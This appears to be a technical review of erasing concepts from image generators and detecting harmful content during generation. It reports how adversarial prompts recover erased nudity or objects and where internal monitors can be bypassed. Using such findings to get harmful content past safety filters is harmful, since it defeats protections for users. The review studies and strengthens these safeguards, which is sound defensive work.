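*Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that a few neurons in the cross-attention layers, in many cases just one, are responsible for a given memorised picture. Switching those neurons off stops the generator from copying the picture.

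*Finding DoRI* (2025) argues that memorised pictures are not actually localised in particular neurons or weights. The study found that methods that remove the supposedly responsible neurons or weights eliminate the picture only if they also harm the generator's output in general. As further evidence, it reports that text embeddings that lead to the same memorised picture are scattered widely instead of lying close to the caption's embedding. Different embeddings that produce the same picture can also cause quite different activations inside the network, and different removal methods select inconsistent sets of weights for the same picture.

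The two sets of results are compatible if the claim in *Finding NeMo* is narrower than it sounds. Switching off a neuron can stop the original caption from producing the picture, but this doesn't show that the neuron stores the picture, because another input may still produce it by a path that avoids the neuron. *Finding DoRI* has better evidence about where the picture is stored because it tested other inputs. It also reports that removal is more robust when fine-tuning doesn't assume that the picture is stored locally.

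Both studies examined memorised pictures, so neither directly shows how a generator represents a general concept such as blood. But if a model can produce one fixed picture through several internal routes, it probably also has several for a concept that appears in many forms.

### What remains after erasure

After researchers erase a concept from an image generator, the generator may have lost the ability to draw it, or the usual prompts may no longer produce it. To find out which, they test the altered generator with prompts written or optimised to bring the concept back.

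Cywiński and Deja compared 12 erasure methods on 143 prompts that make the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nudity. The table shows how often the model still produced nudity after erasure with five of these methods.

| Erasure method | Original prompts | Prompts adapted to defeat the erasure |
|---|---:|---:|
| UCE | 21.8% | 79.6% |
| MACE | 9.1% | 74.6% |
| SalUn | 1.4% | 11.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 2.1% |
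| SAeUron | 0.0% | 1.4% |

With the adapted prompts, seven of the 12 erasure methods failed more than 70% of the time, so the concept was plainly still in those generators. Low failure rates are harder to interpret, because the concept may still be recoverable in a way the test didn't find.

The results for objects were worse. In tests by Cassano and colleagues, prompts of this kind cut SAeUron's removal rate from 83.7% to 34.2%, and SAEmnesia's from 97.6% to 57.5%. In a second stress test, SAEmnesia's rate fell only from 97.5% to 97.0%, so a good result in one such test evidently doesn't predict the result in another.

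Cywiński and Deja, who saw a similar drop, argue that it mostly reflects the scoring. Their method often leaves a picture with no object in it, but the classifier still has to assign one of the 20 labels, so its answer is close to random. Over 20 attempts, random guessing would pick the target at least once about 64% of the time, and the test would count this as a return of the concept. As evidence, they report that the similarity between the pictures and the target's name barely changed, from 0.233 to 0.240.

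This explanation is plausible, but it also casts doubt on the favourable numbers. If a classifier's output is unreliable when an image has no clear object, then "not recognised as a dog" can mean that the dog is gone, that it is badly drawn, or that the whole image is garbled. Removal rates should come with a check by people or by a detector that has a "none" option.

Much more of the concept survives in the newer generators. Kumar and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 with four sets of adversarial prompts. The unmodified model produced the forbidden content 58% to 67% of the time, and the edited model produced it 25% to 37% of the time. Rival methods did worse in the same tests.

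None of these experiments measured the effect on requests close to the limit of what is allowed. The nudity experiments checked for side effects mainly with everyday captions, so a method could do well on those and still spoil pictures of swimmers or surgical patients.

### What several routes mean for a monitor

A detector that reads the activations at one layer will miss any blood that the generator draws without changing those activations in the usual way. *Finding DoRI* shows that the same picture can arise from quite different activations, so a detector trained on ordinary captions may have learned to recognize only the activations that such captions usually produce.

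However, a concept that takes several routes through a model is easier to detect than to erase, because a detector needs only one place where the concept always leaves a readable trace, while erasure has to block every route. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, both routes for text carry information from the same prompt. If "blood" normally passes through both, editing only one will not erase it, but a detector on either could find it and would fail only when the concept bypasses that route.

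Any blood in the finished picture must eventually appear in the latent, whichever layers produced it. A detector on the latent is therefore harder to bypass than one on the text embedding. But it can't detect the blood until it has formed, and stopping generation at that point saves less computation.

### Why steering and detection need different directions

It is tempting to take a direction that successfully removes a concept and use it as a detector. A small example shows why this can fail. Imagine a layer with two units, in which an amount of blood $b$ and an amount of red fabric $r$ produce the activations

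$$a_1 = b + r, \qquad a_2 = r .$$

Pushing along (1, 0) adds blood and nothing else, because it raises $b$ and leaves $r$ unchanged. But reading along (1, 0) gives $a_1$, which is 3 both for a wound with $b=3$ and for a red curtain with $r=3$. A monitor that used this direction to detect blood would therefore raise false alarms on red curtains.

The best detector is $a_1-a_2$, which equals $b$ exactly and corresponds to the direction (1, −1). This direction is poor for steering because adding it to the activations raises the blood by 2 but also lowers the red fabric by 1, so the wound grows and the curtain fades. The best directions for detecting and steering are the same only when the concept doesn't overlap in the activations with other things in the picture, and blood overlaps with many harmless things.

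A direction that detects a concept well may also have no effect when used for steering, if later layers do not use the information it carries. Huang and Chang found such activations in a counting network. Conversely, features that respond only weakly or unreliably to an object can still remove it from a picture when SAeUron applies large negative multipliers to them. Steering succeeds if the average picture changes as intended, but a detector has to classify individual pictures correctly, including the difficult ones.

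Features chosen to erase a concept can sometimes also detect it. Cassano and colleagues classified the 20 benchmark objects using only the features they had chosen for erasure, and did nearly as well as with all the features at most denoising steps. Cywiński and Deja ran a similar test on the unprompted pass of guidance, so that the classifier could not read the prompt's words directly from that pass, and their chosen features were also accurate at most steps. But distinguishing jellyfish from sandwiches is much easier than distinguishing a wound from a red curtain, which a safety monitor may need to do.

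## Trials of monitors that read the generator while it works

Researchers have built detectors of harmful content at several points between the prompt and the finished picture, and most report catching around 90% or more of harmful requests. The meaning of that figure depends on how each study defined a harmful request, and most labelled the prompt rather than the resulting picture.

### Detectors on the text embedding

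The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words, which users can evade with synonyms. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the list but compares meanings instead of spellings. It adds a small network to CLIP's text encoder, which several versions of Stable Diffusion use. The network turns a prompt and a listed concept, such as "murder", into two vectors, giving extra weight to the words in the prompt that relate to the concept. The detector blocks the prompt if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction for any concept on the list.

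A language model wrote the training prompts around 578 harmful concepts, with a harmless twin for each prompt. For instance, "a man gets killed" became "a man gets kissed". Without the twins, the AUROC on prompts that used synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607.

The full dataset, CoPro, has 226,104 prompts and includes 145 further concepts for testing. The detector's AUROC was 0.985 on the training concepts and 0.944 on the new ones, which were on the list during the test. An operator can therefore extend the list without retraining, but only to harms somebody has thought of. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues also tried the detector on a mixture of I2P prompts and harmless captions, where its accuracy was 70% with the full list and 56% with a tenth of it.

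*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the list with an ordinary classifier, a three-layer network. The text encoder adds a marker to the end of every prompt, and the vector at that position summarises the prompt. The classifier takes this vector as input, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers. Qi and colleagues trained it on about 80% of a set of 19,860 prompts. The full set contained 9,275 harmless captions from the web, and the rest were harmful prompts written to get past safeguards.

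The classifier missed 5.48% of the sexual prompts in I2P and 1.40% of the others. On three more collections that it had not been trained on, it missed between 0.01% and 2.78%. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of the web captions kept for testing and 0.15% of captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with one-sentence descriptions. When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it removes words until the embedding looks safe and then generates a picture from the remaining words, so a user whose prompt is wrongly flagged still gets a picture, but with some detail missing.

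The approach also worked on FLUX, which uses a second, larger text encoder. After being retrained on that encoder's vectors, the classifier missed 6.44% of I2P's sexual prompts.

### A classifier on the predicted noise

In-Generation Detection, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a network of five fully connected layers that takes as input the noise Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at denoising step 5 of 50. They trained the network on 1,400 prompts from I2P and 1,400 captions from COCO, labelling every prompt harmful and every caption harmless.

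The classifier correctly sorted 90.96% of a test set of 647 other I2P prompts and an equal number of captions. On prompts written to get past filters, again mixed with captions, it reached 93.94%. The study reports the average of these two figures, 92.45%, as its main result. At the threshold that caught 95% of the plain I2P prompts, the classifier also flagged 26.12% of the captions.

Small test sets make some of these numbers unreliable. The false-positive rate at that threshold was 26% with 100 sexual prompts from I2P, but 6% with 200 others from the same category. A gap of a few points between two methods in a test like this is weak evidence that one is better.

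Two further results suggest that the signal is easy to extract. Yang and colleagues also tried a three-layer network, which had an AUROC of 0.965, slightly above the five-layer network's 0.955. Its accuracy was 50.15%, no better than chance, so it evidently ranked the prompts well but had its threshold in the wrong place. A ten-layer network did worse, with an AUROC of 0.928. Combining the predicted noise from ten steps raised the AUROC to 0.998, but this requires waiting until generation ends.

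The results by step are harder to explain. Accuracy was 91.0% at step 5, fell to 80.8% at step 15, and rose to 90.3% at step 50. If the classifier were recognising harm in the partly formed picture, its accuracy should have risen as the picture became clearer.

### Matching activations to kinds of harm

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) describes Wukong, a detector that reads SDXL's denoising network, a U-Net, at step 10 of 50 and reuses part of its cross-attention. In cross-attention, one learned matrix transforms the activations at each position of the image, and another transforms the vector for each word of the prompt. A large product between the two results means that the position matches the word.

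Wukong keeps both matrices but replaces the user's words with seven fixed ones, each standing for a kind of harm, such as "violence", "sexual" and "wound" (for self-harm). It then computes

$$F = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V .$$

$Q$ has one row for each of the seven words, $K$ has one row for each position in the image, and $d$ is the length of these rows. $V$ describes the content at each position and is computed with a matrix the researchers add. The softmax turns each word's matches into weights that add up to 1. If the weights for "violence" are 0.9 on a patch in one corner and 0.1 in total on the rest of the image, the "violence" row of $F$ mostly describes that patch. A small trained network converts the seven rows into seven probabilities, and the system stops generation if any of them exceeds 0.5.

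Liu, Zhang and Long labelled pictures instead of prompts. Wukong reached an AUROC of 0.9547 on their dataset and 0.8765 on I2P, which they had not used for training. OpenAI's moderation model was the best of seven detectors that use only the text, with 0.7829 on their dataset and 0.8183 on I2P. Latent Guard scored 0.6159 on I2P.

The gain of about 0.06 over the text detectors on I2P is some evidence that the activations add information beyond the prompt's words. But Wukong, unlike OpenAI's model, was trained on thousands of labelled pictures. A better baseline would be a classifier trained on text embeddings with the same picture labels. It could learn, for example, that SDXL rarely draws certain kinds of harm even when the prompt calls for them.

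To test whether the cross-attention helped, Liu, Zhang and Long replaced it with a plain average over all positions. The AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.865 on their own data and from 0.877 to 0.805 on I2P. Weighting some positions more than others clearly helps, as one would expect if the harm occupies a small part of the picture. The comparison doesn't show that the generator's own matrices are better for this than newly trained ones would be.

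Wukong's AUROC was already above 0.7 at the first denoising step, when the latent is pure noise, and it peaked within ten steps. Much of that initial signal presumably comes from the prompt, because there is hardly any picture yet. But even a single step can have a lasting effect. In one example, Liu, Zhang and Long gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step only, then switched to a prompt about a dog on the grass, and the finished picture still contained blood.

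### Attention maps used for steering

Attention maps record how strongly each position in the image uses information from each word and from the other positions. Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a logistic regression on these maps for every layer and attention head of FLUX.1-dev. A penalty on the size of its weights pushes most of them to zero, so the regression uses only a few parts of each map.

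Azam and colleagues used the regression to steer the generator rather than to block requests. At every denoising step, their system shifts attention away from the patterns that the regression associates with harm, then runs the step again. They tested it on a copy of FLUX with extra weights for producing explicit pictures. On I2P prompts, the share of pictures in which an automatic detector found nudity fell from 56.3% to 39.6%. A vision-language model classified 8.1% of the pictures as unsafe before the change and 1.7% after it, so the two graders gave very different estimates of how much harm there was to begin with.

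These effects on the pictures support the view that the attention patterns influence nudity, but they don't show how accurate the regression would be as a monitor.

### The difference that the prompt makes

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, tested a very simple detector on five generators, the widest range in any of these studies. Their method, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception, compares the two runs that classifier-free guidance makes at every step, one with the prompt and one without.

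The detector takes the activations from one block near the middle of the network, $H_t^{p}$ in the prompted run and $H_t^{\varnothing}$ in the unprompted one, and subtracts:

$$D_t = H_t^{p} - H_t^{\varnothing} .$$

The generator has already computed both terms, so the subtraction costs almost nothing. At each position, $D_t$ has one number for each channel, and the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 1,280 channels. The detector reduces each channel to two summaries. If the channel's values at the $P$ positions in the image are $d_1,\dots,d_P$, the summaries are their mean $m$ and their root mean square $r$, or RMS:

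$$m = \frac{d_1+\dots+d_P}{P}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2+\dots+d_P^2}{P}} .$$

The detector also adds a tiny constant under the root to keep the calculation stable. An invented picture with four positions shows why both summaries are useful:

| Effect of the prompt on one channel | Mean | RMS |
|---|---:|---:|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 0 | 2 |

The mean is the same for a weak effect everywhere and a strong effect in one place, and it doesn't detect the third case at all. The RMS distinguishes the first two cases but discards the sign.

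The detector collects these summaries at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. With 1,280 channels, that makes 7,680 numbers. It puts them on a common scale and then uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the 128 combinations that vary most across the training examples. After rescaling these combinations to equal variance, it computes a weighted sum

$$s(x) = w^{\top} v(x) + b ,$$

where $v(x)$ contains the 128 values and logistic regression supplies the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Li and colleagues trained a separate detector for nudity and for violence on each generator, with only 144 straightforward examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones. They included no prompts written to defeat safeguards.

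#### Setting the threshold

To decide when a score is high enough to stop generation, the system compares it with the scores of 200 other harmless examples. If $n$ is the number of these examples and $s_i$ are their scores, it calculates

$$p_{\text{safe}}(s) = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

and flags the request if the result is at most 0.075. With 200 examples, this means flagging a request when no more than 14 of them score as high. If future harmless requests come from the same distribution as the 200 examples, the expected false-positive rate is at most 7.5%, whatever the detector reads.

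With all three steps combined, the measured rate averaged 4.2%. Detectors that read only step 5, 10 or 15 averaged 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4%, although Li and colleagues calibrated each in the same way. The most likely reason is that the harmless prompts in the test differed from those used for calibration, in which case the guarantee did not apply. An operator would face the same problem whenever users began asking for new kinds of harmless pictures.

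#### Results on five generators

For the comparison with other detectors, Li and colleagues replaced the calibration rule with thresholds set on the test data. Each detector's threshold limited its false-positive rate to at most 5% (15 of 300 harmless prompts). This treats the detectors equally, though an operator could not choose a threshold this way. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that four of the detectors caught, with nudity and violence weighted equally.

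| Generator | Li and colleagues | In-Generation Detection | Wukong | Latent Guard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.9% | 90.8% | 84.2% | 40.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 94.8% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 40.3% |
| SDXL | 94.8% | 83.8% | 80.0% | 42.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 92.4% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 42.8% |
| Z-Image | 95.8% | 79.8% | 76.2% | 41.2% |

The new detector had the highest rate in 37 of the 40 combinations of generator and prompt collection. Its lowest rate was 78.35%, for one collection of adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On I2P, it caught 95% to 100% of the nudity prompts but only 83% to 92% of the violence prompts. Stopping flagged requests at step 15 cut their generation time by 61% to 72%.

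The last two generators are transformers, and Li and colleagues had to adapt some of the competing methods to run on them, so part of the drop in those methods' results may come from the adaptation. Liu, Zhang and Long designed Wukong for U-Nets and left its extension to transformers as future work.

#### Which layers and steps are informative

The detector usually worked best when it read the middle of the network. On SDXL, it caught 73.57% of nudity prompts when reading the earliest layer tested and 97.62% when reading the middle block. On Z-Image, it caught 42.41% of violence prompts at layer 0 and 95.50% at layer 14.

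The monitor caught 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts using step 5 alone. For the two categories combined, it caught 92.2% using step 15 alone and 94.5% using all three steps. Most of these prompts can therefore be caught after a tenth of the denoising steps.

#### Whether the read-out is linear

Li and colleagues also replaced the logistic regression with a support vector machine, a small neural network and a random forest. The logistic regression did best on average, catching 96.5% of nudity prompts and 92.5% of violence prompts. This suggests that a simple weighted sum of the summaries is enough. However, more flexible classifiers can easily learn accidental patterns from only 400 training examples, and they might do as well with more data.

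These results also don't show that the generators encode nudity and violence linearly, because the RMS squares the activations before the regression uses them. Of the two summaries, only the mean is linear. A detector using only means caught 85.93% of harmful prompts, one using only the RMS caught 82.56%, and one using both caught 94.50%. So the linear summary recovers most of the signal, and adding the RMS improves detection. The RMS may be picking up effects that are strong but local, like the (4, 0, 0, 0) in the example.

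#### Prompt or picture

The subtraction probably makes this detector especially sensitive to the prompt. Both runs start from the same latent, so anything already visible in it affects both sets of activations and tends to cancel out, leaving mostly the effect of the prompt. This helps if the aim is to recognise a harmful request, but it may hide harm that the generator has added on its own.

If the detector mainly recovers information about the prompt, a classifier on the text embedding should do about as well. SafeGuider, which uses such a classifier, caught 94.5% of I2P's sexual prompts and 98.6% of the others, while flagging less than 1% of ordinary captions. These results aren't directly comparable with Li and colleagues', because the two studies used different harmless prompts and different selections from I2P, and SafeGuider had about 40 times as many training examples. But Li and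 colleagues didn't compare their detector with a text-embedding classifier trained on the same 400 examples, so it's hard to know how much the activations contribute.

### Labelling by prompt

SafeGuider, In-Generation Detection and the detector by Li and colleagues all score highly on I2P, and all three studies count its prompts as harmful. The collection was not designed to support that label. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues built it from Lexica, an online gallery of generated pictures and their prompts. They searched for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and self-harm, and kept the prompts of the top 250 pictures for each search. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts.

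Lexica finds pictures by comparing the search words with the pictures themselves, so a prompt could enter the collection because of how one picture happened to look. Schramowski and colleagues warn that the prompts are likely, but not certain, to produce inappropriate pictures. They label a prompt "hard" if it does so most of the time. They also found no apparent link between the most frequent words in the prompts and inappropriate pictures.

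Liu, Zhang and Long measured how often a given prompt produces a harmful picture. They generated ten pictures for each prompt, changing only the seed, the number that determines the starting noise. The prompts came from I2P, CoPro (which includes harmless prompts) and their own dataset, Wukong-Demons.

| Collection | Harmful pictures | Prompts with at least one harmful picture in ten |
|---|---:|---:|
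| CoPro | 21.35% | 56.14% |
| I2P | 32.28% | 82.77% |
| Wukong-Demons | 54.29% | 90.26% |

About two-thirds of the pictures from I2P prompts were therefore harmless. This affects how to interpret the scores for In-Generation Detection, because half of its test prompts came from I2P and half from COCO. A perfect detector of harmful pictures would flag about 32% of the first half and none of the second, so its accuracy under Yang and colleagues' labels would be about 66%. Their classifier scored 91%, which a perfect detector would reach only if about 82% of the I2P pictures were harmful.

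The 32.28% comes from another study. Stable Diffusion 1.5 may produce harmful pictures more often than the generator used there, but it would have to do so far more often to account for the difference. Yang and colleagues define a prompt as harmful if the image generated from it contains forbidden content, so many of their labels are probably wrong.

A classifier trained on such labels can succeed by detecting where a prompt came from. Gallery prompts often specify a painter's style or a digital illustration, whereas COCO captions plainly describe photographs. The predicted noise could reflect that difference as easily as harmful content such as blood. When Yang and colleagues used their classifier to sort prompts by category, it correctly identified 94% of the captions but at most 67% of the prompts in any category of harm, compared with 12.5% from guessing. This gap would be expected if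 captions stand out as a group, but the categories of harm also overlap, which makes them harder to tell apart.

Yang and colleagues also tested the classifier on 500 openly offensive prompts from the web forum 4chan, chosen partly because their sentence structure resembled that of COCO captions. It still reached an accuracy of 89.7% and an AUROC of 0.948, which counts against the idea that it responds only to style. The classifier must respond to something in the content, but it is unclear whether that is the harm itself or merely subjects that are rare in COCO.

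The detector by Li and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it was not trained on I2P prompts, so it could not learn what they have in common. But every flagged I2P prompt still counts as a success in its true-positive rate, including those that would have produced a harmless picture.

The labels also distort comparisons with text filters. OpenAI's moderation model was 57.5% accurate on the I2P test by Yang and colleagues, which means it flagged about 15% of the I2P prompts if it flagged no captions. Some of the prompts it appeared to miss would probably have produced harmless pictures, so letting them through was correct.

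Labelling by prompt is defensible if an operator wants to refuse any request that carries a serious risk, since 82.77% of I2P prompts produced at least one harmful picture in ten tries. Li and colleagues say openly that they label this way, and they aim to stop harmful requests whether or not the requests produce a harmful picture. But an operator who refused every I2P prompt would stop about two harmless pictures for each harmful one. And if the goal is to judge the prompt, the obvious method is to read the prompt or its embedding. The main reason to monitor the denoising network is that a harmful prompt and a harmful picture are not the same thing. Yang and colleagues make this point in *FlowGuard*, and *InGuard* adds a detector on the latent because some harmful content can pass a check on the embedding.

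### Comparing seeds of one prompt

Liu, Zhang and Long built Wukong-Demons to fix the labelling problem. For each of seven kinds of harm, GPT-4o-mini listed 50 concepts and wrote about 20 prompts for each concept, for a total of 7,640 prompts. The researchers generated ten pictures from each prompt and recorded the seeds so that others can reproduce the pictures. GPT-4o-mini labelled all 76,400 pictures, and OpenAI's moderation model checked the labels. People reviewed about 10% of the pictures, mostly those on which the two models disagreed.

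With these labels, the same prompt can be harmful with one seed and harmless with another, so a detector that uses only the prompt can't be right every time. It can still do well because the evaluation used one randomly chosen seed for each prompt. For example, if half the prompts in a test produce harm nine times out of ten and the other half once in ten, a detector that uses no information about individual pictures but ranks all the risky prompts above the others would have an AUROC of 0.90.

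Ordinary captions also make the test easier. Liu, Zhang and Long added COCO captions to both the training and test data, with one caption per prompt in training. If the I2P test had the same mixture and no caption produced a harmful picture, a detector that only distinguished I2P prompts from captions would score about 0.80. Wukong scored 0.8765, which is about 0.08 above that detector, a much smaller margin than its lead of about 0.38 over 0.5.

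A cleaner test would compare pictures from the same prompt. For every prompt with both kinds of picture, it would pair each harmful one with each harmless one and count how often the monitor gives the harmful one the higher score:

$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Pr\big(s(p_i,z^{+}) > s(p_i,z^{-})\big) .$$

Here $N$ is the number of such prompts, $z^{+}$ is a seed that makes prompt $p_i$ produce a harmful picture, and $z^{-}$ is a seed that makes it produce a harmless one. Ties count as half. A prompt with four harmful pictures and six harmless ones gives 24 pairs. If the monitor ranks 18 of them correctly, that prompt scores 0.75.

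Both sides of every pair use the same prompt, so they don't differ in wording, style or source. A prompt filter, Latent Guard and SafeGuider would all score exactly 0.5, because neither the prompt nor its text embedding depends on the seed. A monitor on the activations or the predicted noise could score higher only by using information about the particular picture being formed. Running the test at each denoising step would show when that information appears. The scores at step 5 could be much lower than the published ones, which include everything the monitor learns from the prompt.

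Enough prompts are available for this. Out of every 100 I2P prompts, about 83 produce at least one harmful picture in ten, for a total of about 323 harmful pictures. At most 27 of those 83 could have produced ten harmful pictures, because each of the others produced at least one. So at least 56% of I2P prompts produced both harmful and harmless pictures. The same reasoning gives at least 40% for Wukong-Demons, or about 3,000 prompts.

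The labels would need to be better, though. To illustrate how much the seed matters, Liu, Zhang and Long show two pictures of hands made from one suggestive sentence about touching bare skin. GPT-4o-mini labelled one harmless and artistic, and the other sexual because it suggested intimacy. A monitor that gave both pictures the same score would fail on this pair, although many people would also judge them alike. Pairs from one prompt will often be borderline in this way, so people should label them, preferably several people for each picture and without knowing the prompt.

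## Comparisons with classifiers that inspect the finished image

An internal monitor has to predict the image that an output classifier can inspect directly, so it would be surprising if the monitor were more accurate, unless the classifier was poor. The studies that introduced Wukong, FlowGuard and InGuard all include claims about this comparison, but only the InGuard study tests both kinds of detector under similar conditions.

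### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

The best-known output classifier is the safety checker that accompanies Stable Diffusion. According to Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, written for the Stable Diffusion 1.4 model card, the checker compares every generated image with a fixed list of forbidden concepts. The developers keep the list hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

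The checker first uses CLIP to turn the picture into a vector $u$. The code in Hugging Face's *safety checker* stores 17 concept vectors, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, each with its own threshold $w_i$, which the developers set by hand. It flags the picture if, for any concept,

$$\frac{u\cdot c_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert} > w_i .$$

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For example, a picture with the vector (3, 4) and a concept with the vector (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, so a threshold of 0.9 would flag the picture. The code also computes the similarity to three further vectors, labeled "special care".

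The safety checker also relies on concept directions. Once the picture's vector is scaled to length 1, each similarity is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, like the score of a linear probe. However, these directions are in CLIP's representation space rather than the generator's.

The checker's accuracy is hard to judge. CompVis, the research group that shared the model, left the entries for training data, test data and results blank in its *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues decided not to use the checker to measure inappropriate images because of its high false-positive rate, although they considered it suitable for warning users. A monitor that outperformed this checker would not necessarily outperform a good output classifier.

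### Newer output classifiers

Other output classifiers target different kinds of content. *InGuard* lists NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and Q16, which its developers tuned on data about social and moral values. A body-part detector can't be expected to recognise gore, so a low score on a test of mixed harms may only mean that the test included harms the classifier wasn't designed to detect.

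Vision-language models are more flexible because an operator can describe the policy in words. Wang and colleagues, who developed InGuard at Alibaba, used one such model, Qwen3.7-Plus, to label their generated pictures. People checked about 1,000 of its labels and found more than 98% correct. This suggests a large current model can classify finished pictures very well, at least under a policy with explicit rules. However, the figure isn't a true-positive or false-positive rate, and it doesn't show how the model would do on borderline pictures alone.

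A model that supplies the labels for a benchmark is also an output classifier, and it would by definition score perfectly on that benchmark. The comparisons below use smaller classifiers, which cost less to run on every picture but are not the strongest an operator could use.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison needs the same requests, labels and seeds, comparable training, and equal false-positive rates. Using the same seeds means the monitor checks an unfinished version of the image that the output classifier checks once it is finished. Giving the output classifier the unfinished version would test whether it can handle noise, which it never has to do in normal use.

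Labels that describe the finished picture favour the output classifier, but they are the right standard if the aim is to keep harmful pictures from users. Human annotators should assign these labels where possible, because a classifier trained on one AI model's labels can learn that model's mistakes and then be scored as correct for repeating them.

A monitor trained on thousands of pictures from one generator, using the same definition of nudity as the test, has an advantage over a ready-made output classifier that uses a different definition. Retraining the classifier on the same examples could reduce the monitor's lead.

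*InGuard* shows that detectors with similar F1 scores can have different false-positive rates. Wang and colleagues trained a small and a medium-sized version of their latent detector on the same 50,000 examples. The average F1 scores were almost equal, at 92.66% for the small version and 92.87% for the medium one, but the small version wrongly flagged 6.18% of harmless requests and the medium one 9.40%. The medium version also caught more of the harmful cases, 95.59% compared with 92.45%.

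### Wukong's missing comparison

Wukong reads activations inside the denoising network, so testing it against an output classifier would be especially informative. Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that its accuracy is comparable to that of image filters. In an appendix, however, they say they did not directly compare its accuracy with that of image-based safeguards, because those need the complete image and take much more computation to run. They emphasise the gain in efficiency instead.

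All seven baselines in their main comparison read only the prompt. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, reached an AUROC of 0.742 on Wukong-Demons, compared with Wukong's 0.955. GPT-4o-mini had also labelled the pictures in that dataset, so if it had been given the finished pictures, it would presumably have reproduced most of its labels. Its low score therefore shows how much information the prompt lacks, but not how Wukong compares with a classifier that inspects the picture.

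The efficiency claim has better support. Using SDXL on one graphics processor, Liu and colleagues measured 0.401 seconds for initialisation, 0.140 for each denoising step, 0.124 for the classifier and 0.457 for decoding. In their calculation, a request that Wukong stops at step 10 takes

$$0.401 + 9\times 0.140 + 0.117 + 0.124 \approx 1.9 \text{ seconds},$$

where 0.117 is the part of the tenth step that runs before the check. They compare this with more than 10 seconds for generating a picture and then classifying it, a speed-up of over five times. Their own timings give about 7.9 seconds for 50 steps and decoding, so the speed-up would be closer to four times unless the image classifier itself takes two seconds or more.

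In-Generation Detection, the classifier on the predicted noise, has a similar rationale. Yang and colleagues say its advantage over image moderation is that it allows earlier intervention, which does not mean it is more accurate.

### FlowGuard

*FlowGuard*, published in April 2026, includes output classifiers, but Yang and colleagues tested them on unfinished pictures. They mainly wanted to build one detector that works for many generators. Latents differ in size and format between generators, so a detector trained on one kind can't be used directly on another. FlowGuard therefore converts them all into small pictures first.

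#### The linear decoder

A generator's own decoder is a neural network, and running it repeatedly during generation is expensive. FlowGuard replaces it with a linear decoder, which is a weighted sum of the latent's numbers plus an offset:

$$\hat x_t = W z_t + b .$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$ and $\hat x_t$ is the small picture. If one cell of the latent contains (1, 2, 1, 0) and the weights for red are (0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4), then with no offset the amount of red is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6. Two more sets of weights give the green and the blue.

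The smallest of these decoders has only 12 parameters, the number needed to turn four latent numbers into three colour values with the same weights at every position. The largest has about 310,000. Yang and colleagues fitted each decoder by minimising the squared difference between its output and the picture from the generator's own decoder. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and it needs no safety labels.

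The pictures are recognisable but blurred, and their colours are somewhat off. Yang and colleagues justify the method by noting that a smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. That doesn't guarantee a good approximation over the whole range of latents, so the sample pictures are better evidence that the method works.

FlowGuard decodes the current latent rather than a one-step estimate of the clean latent, so the picture contains a lot of noise at early steps. A filter removes the finest detail, where noise tends to hide the content, and a vision transformer classifies what remains. Training starts with pictures from late steps, gradually moves to noisier ones, and penalises the classifier for scoring the same picture differently at different steps.

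#### Seen and unseen generators

Yang and colleagues trained the detector on pictures from five generators and tested it on pictures from those five and four others. For each new generator, they fitted a linear decoder but left the detector unchanged. Qwen3-VL-32B labelled the training pictures and people labelled the test pictures, both using the finished images.

At step 20 of 50, the F1 score on the five familiar generators ranged from 0.859 for FLUX.2 to 0.900 for Stable Diffusion 3. Results on the unfamiliar ones were less even:

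| Unseen generator | Precision | True-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-Image | 0.887 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Z-Image | 0.899 | 0.848 | 0.873 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.855 | 0.650 | 0.739 |
| SDXL | 0.830 | 0.660 | 0.735 |

The detector transferred well to two generators but missed about a third of the harmful pictures from the other two. Shared model family doesn't explain the difference, since the training set included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3 but nothing from the Qwen-Image or Z-Image families. Precision stayed above 0.8 on all four generators, so a lower threshold might catch some of the missed pictures but cause more false alarms. Choosing that threshold would require labelled pictures from the new generator, and the method is meant to avoid needing those.

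#### The output classifiers in the test

The three comparison models were an image classifier from Falconsai, the safety model LlavaGuard-7B and the general vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. Yang and colleagues ran them, without retraining, on the linear decoder's reconstructions from step 20. The models mostly did badly, as expected of classifiers built for clean pictures.

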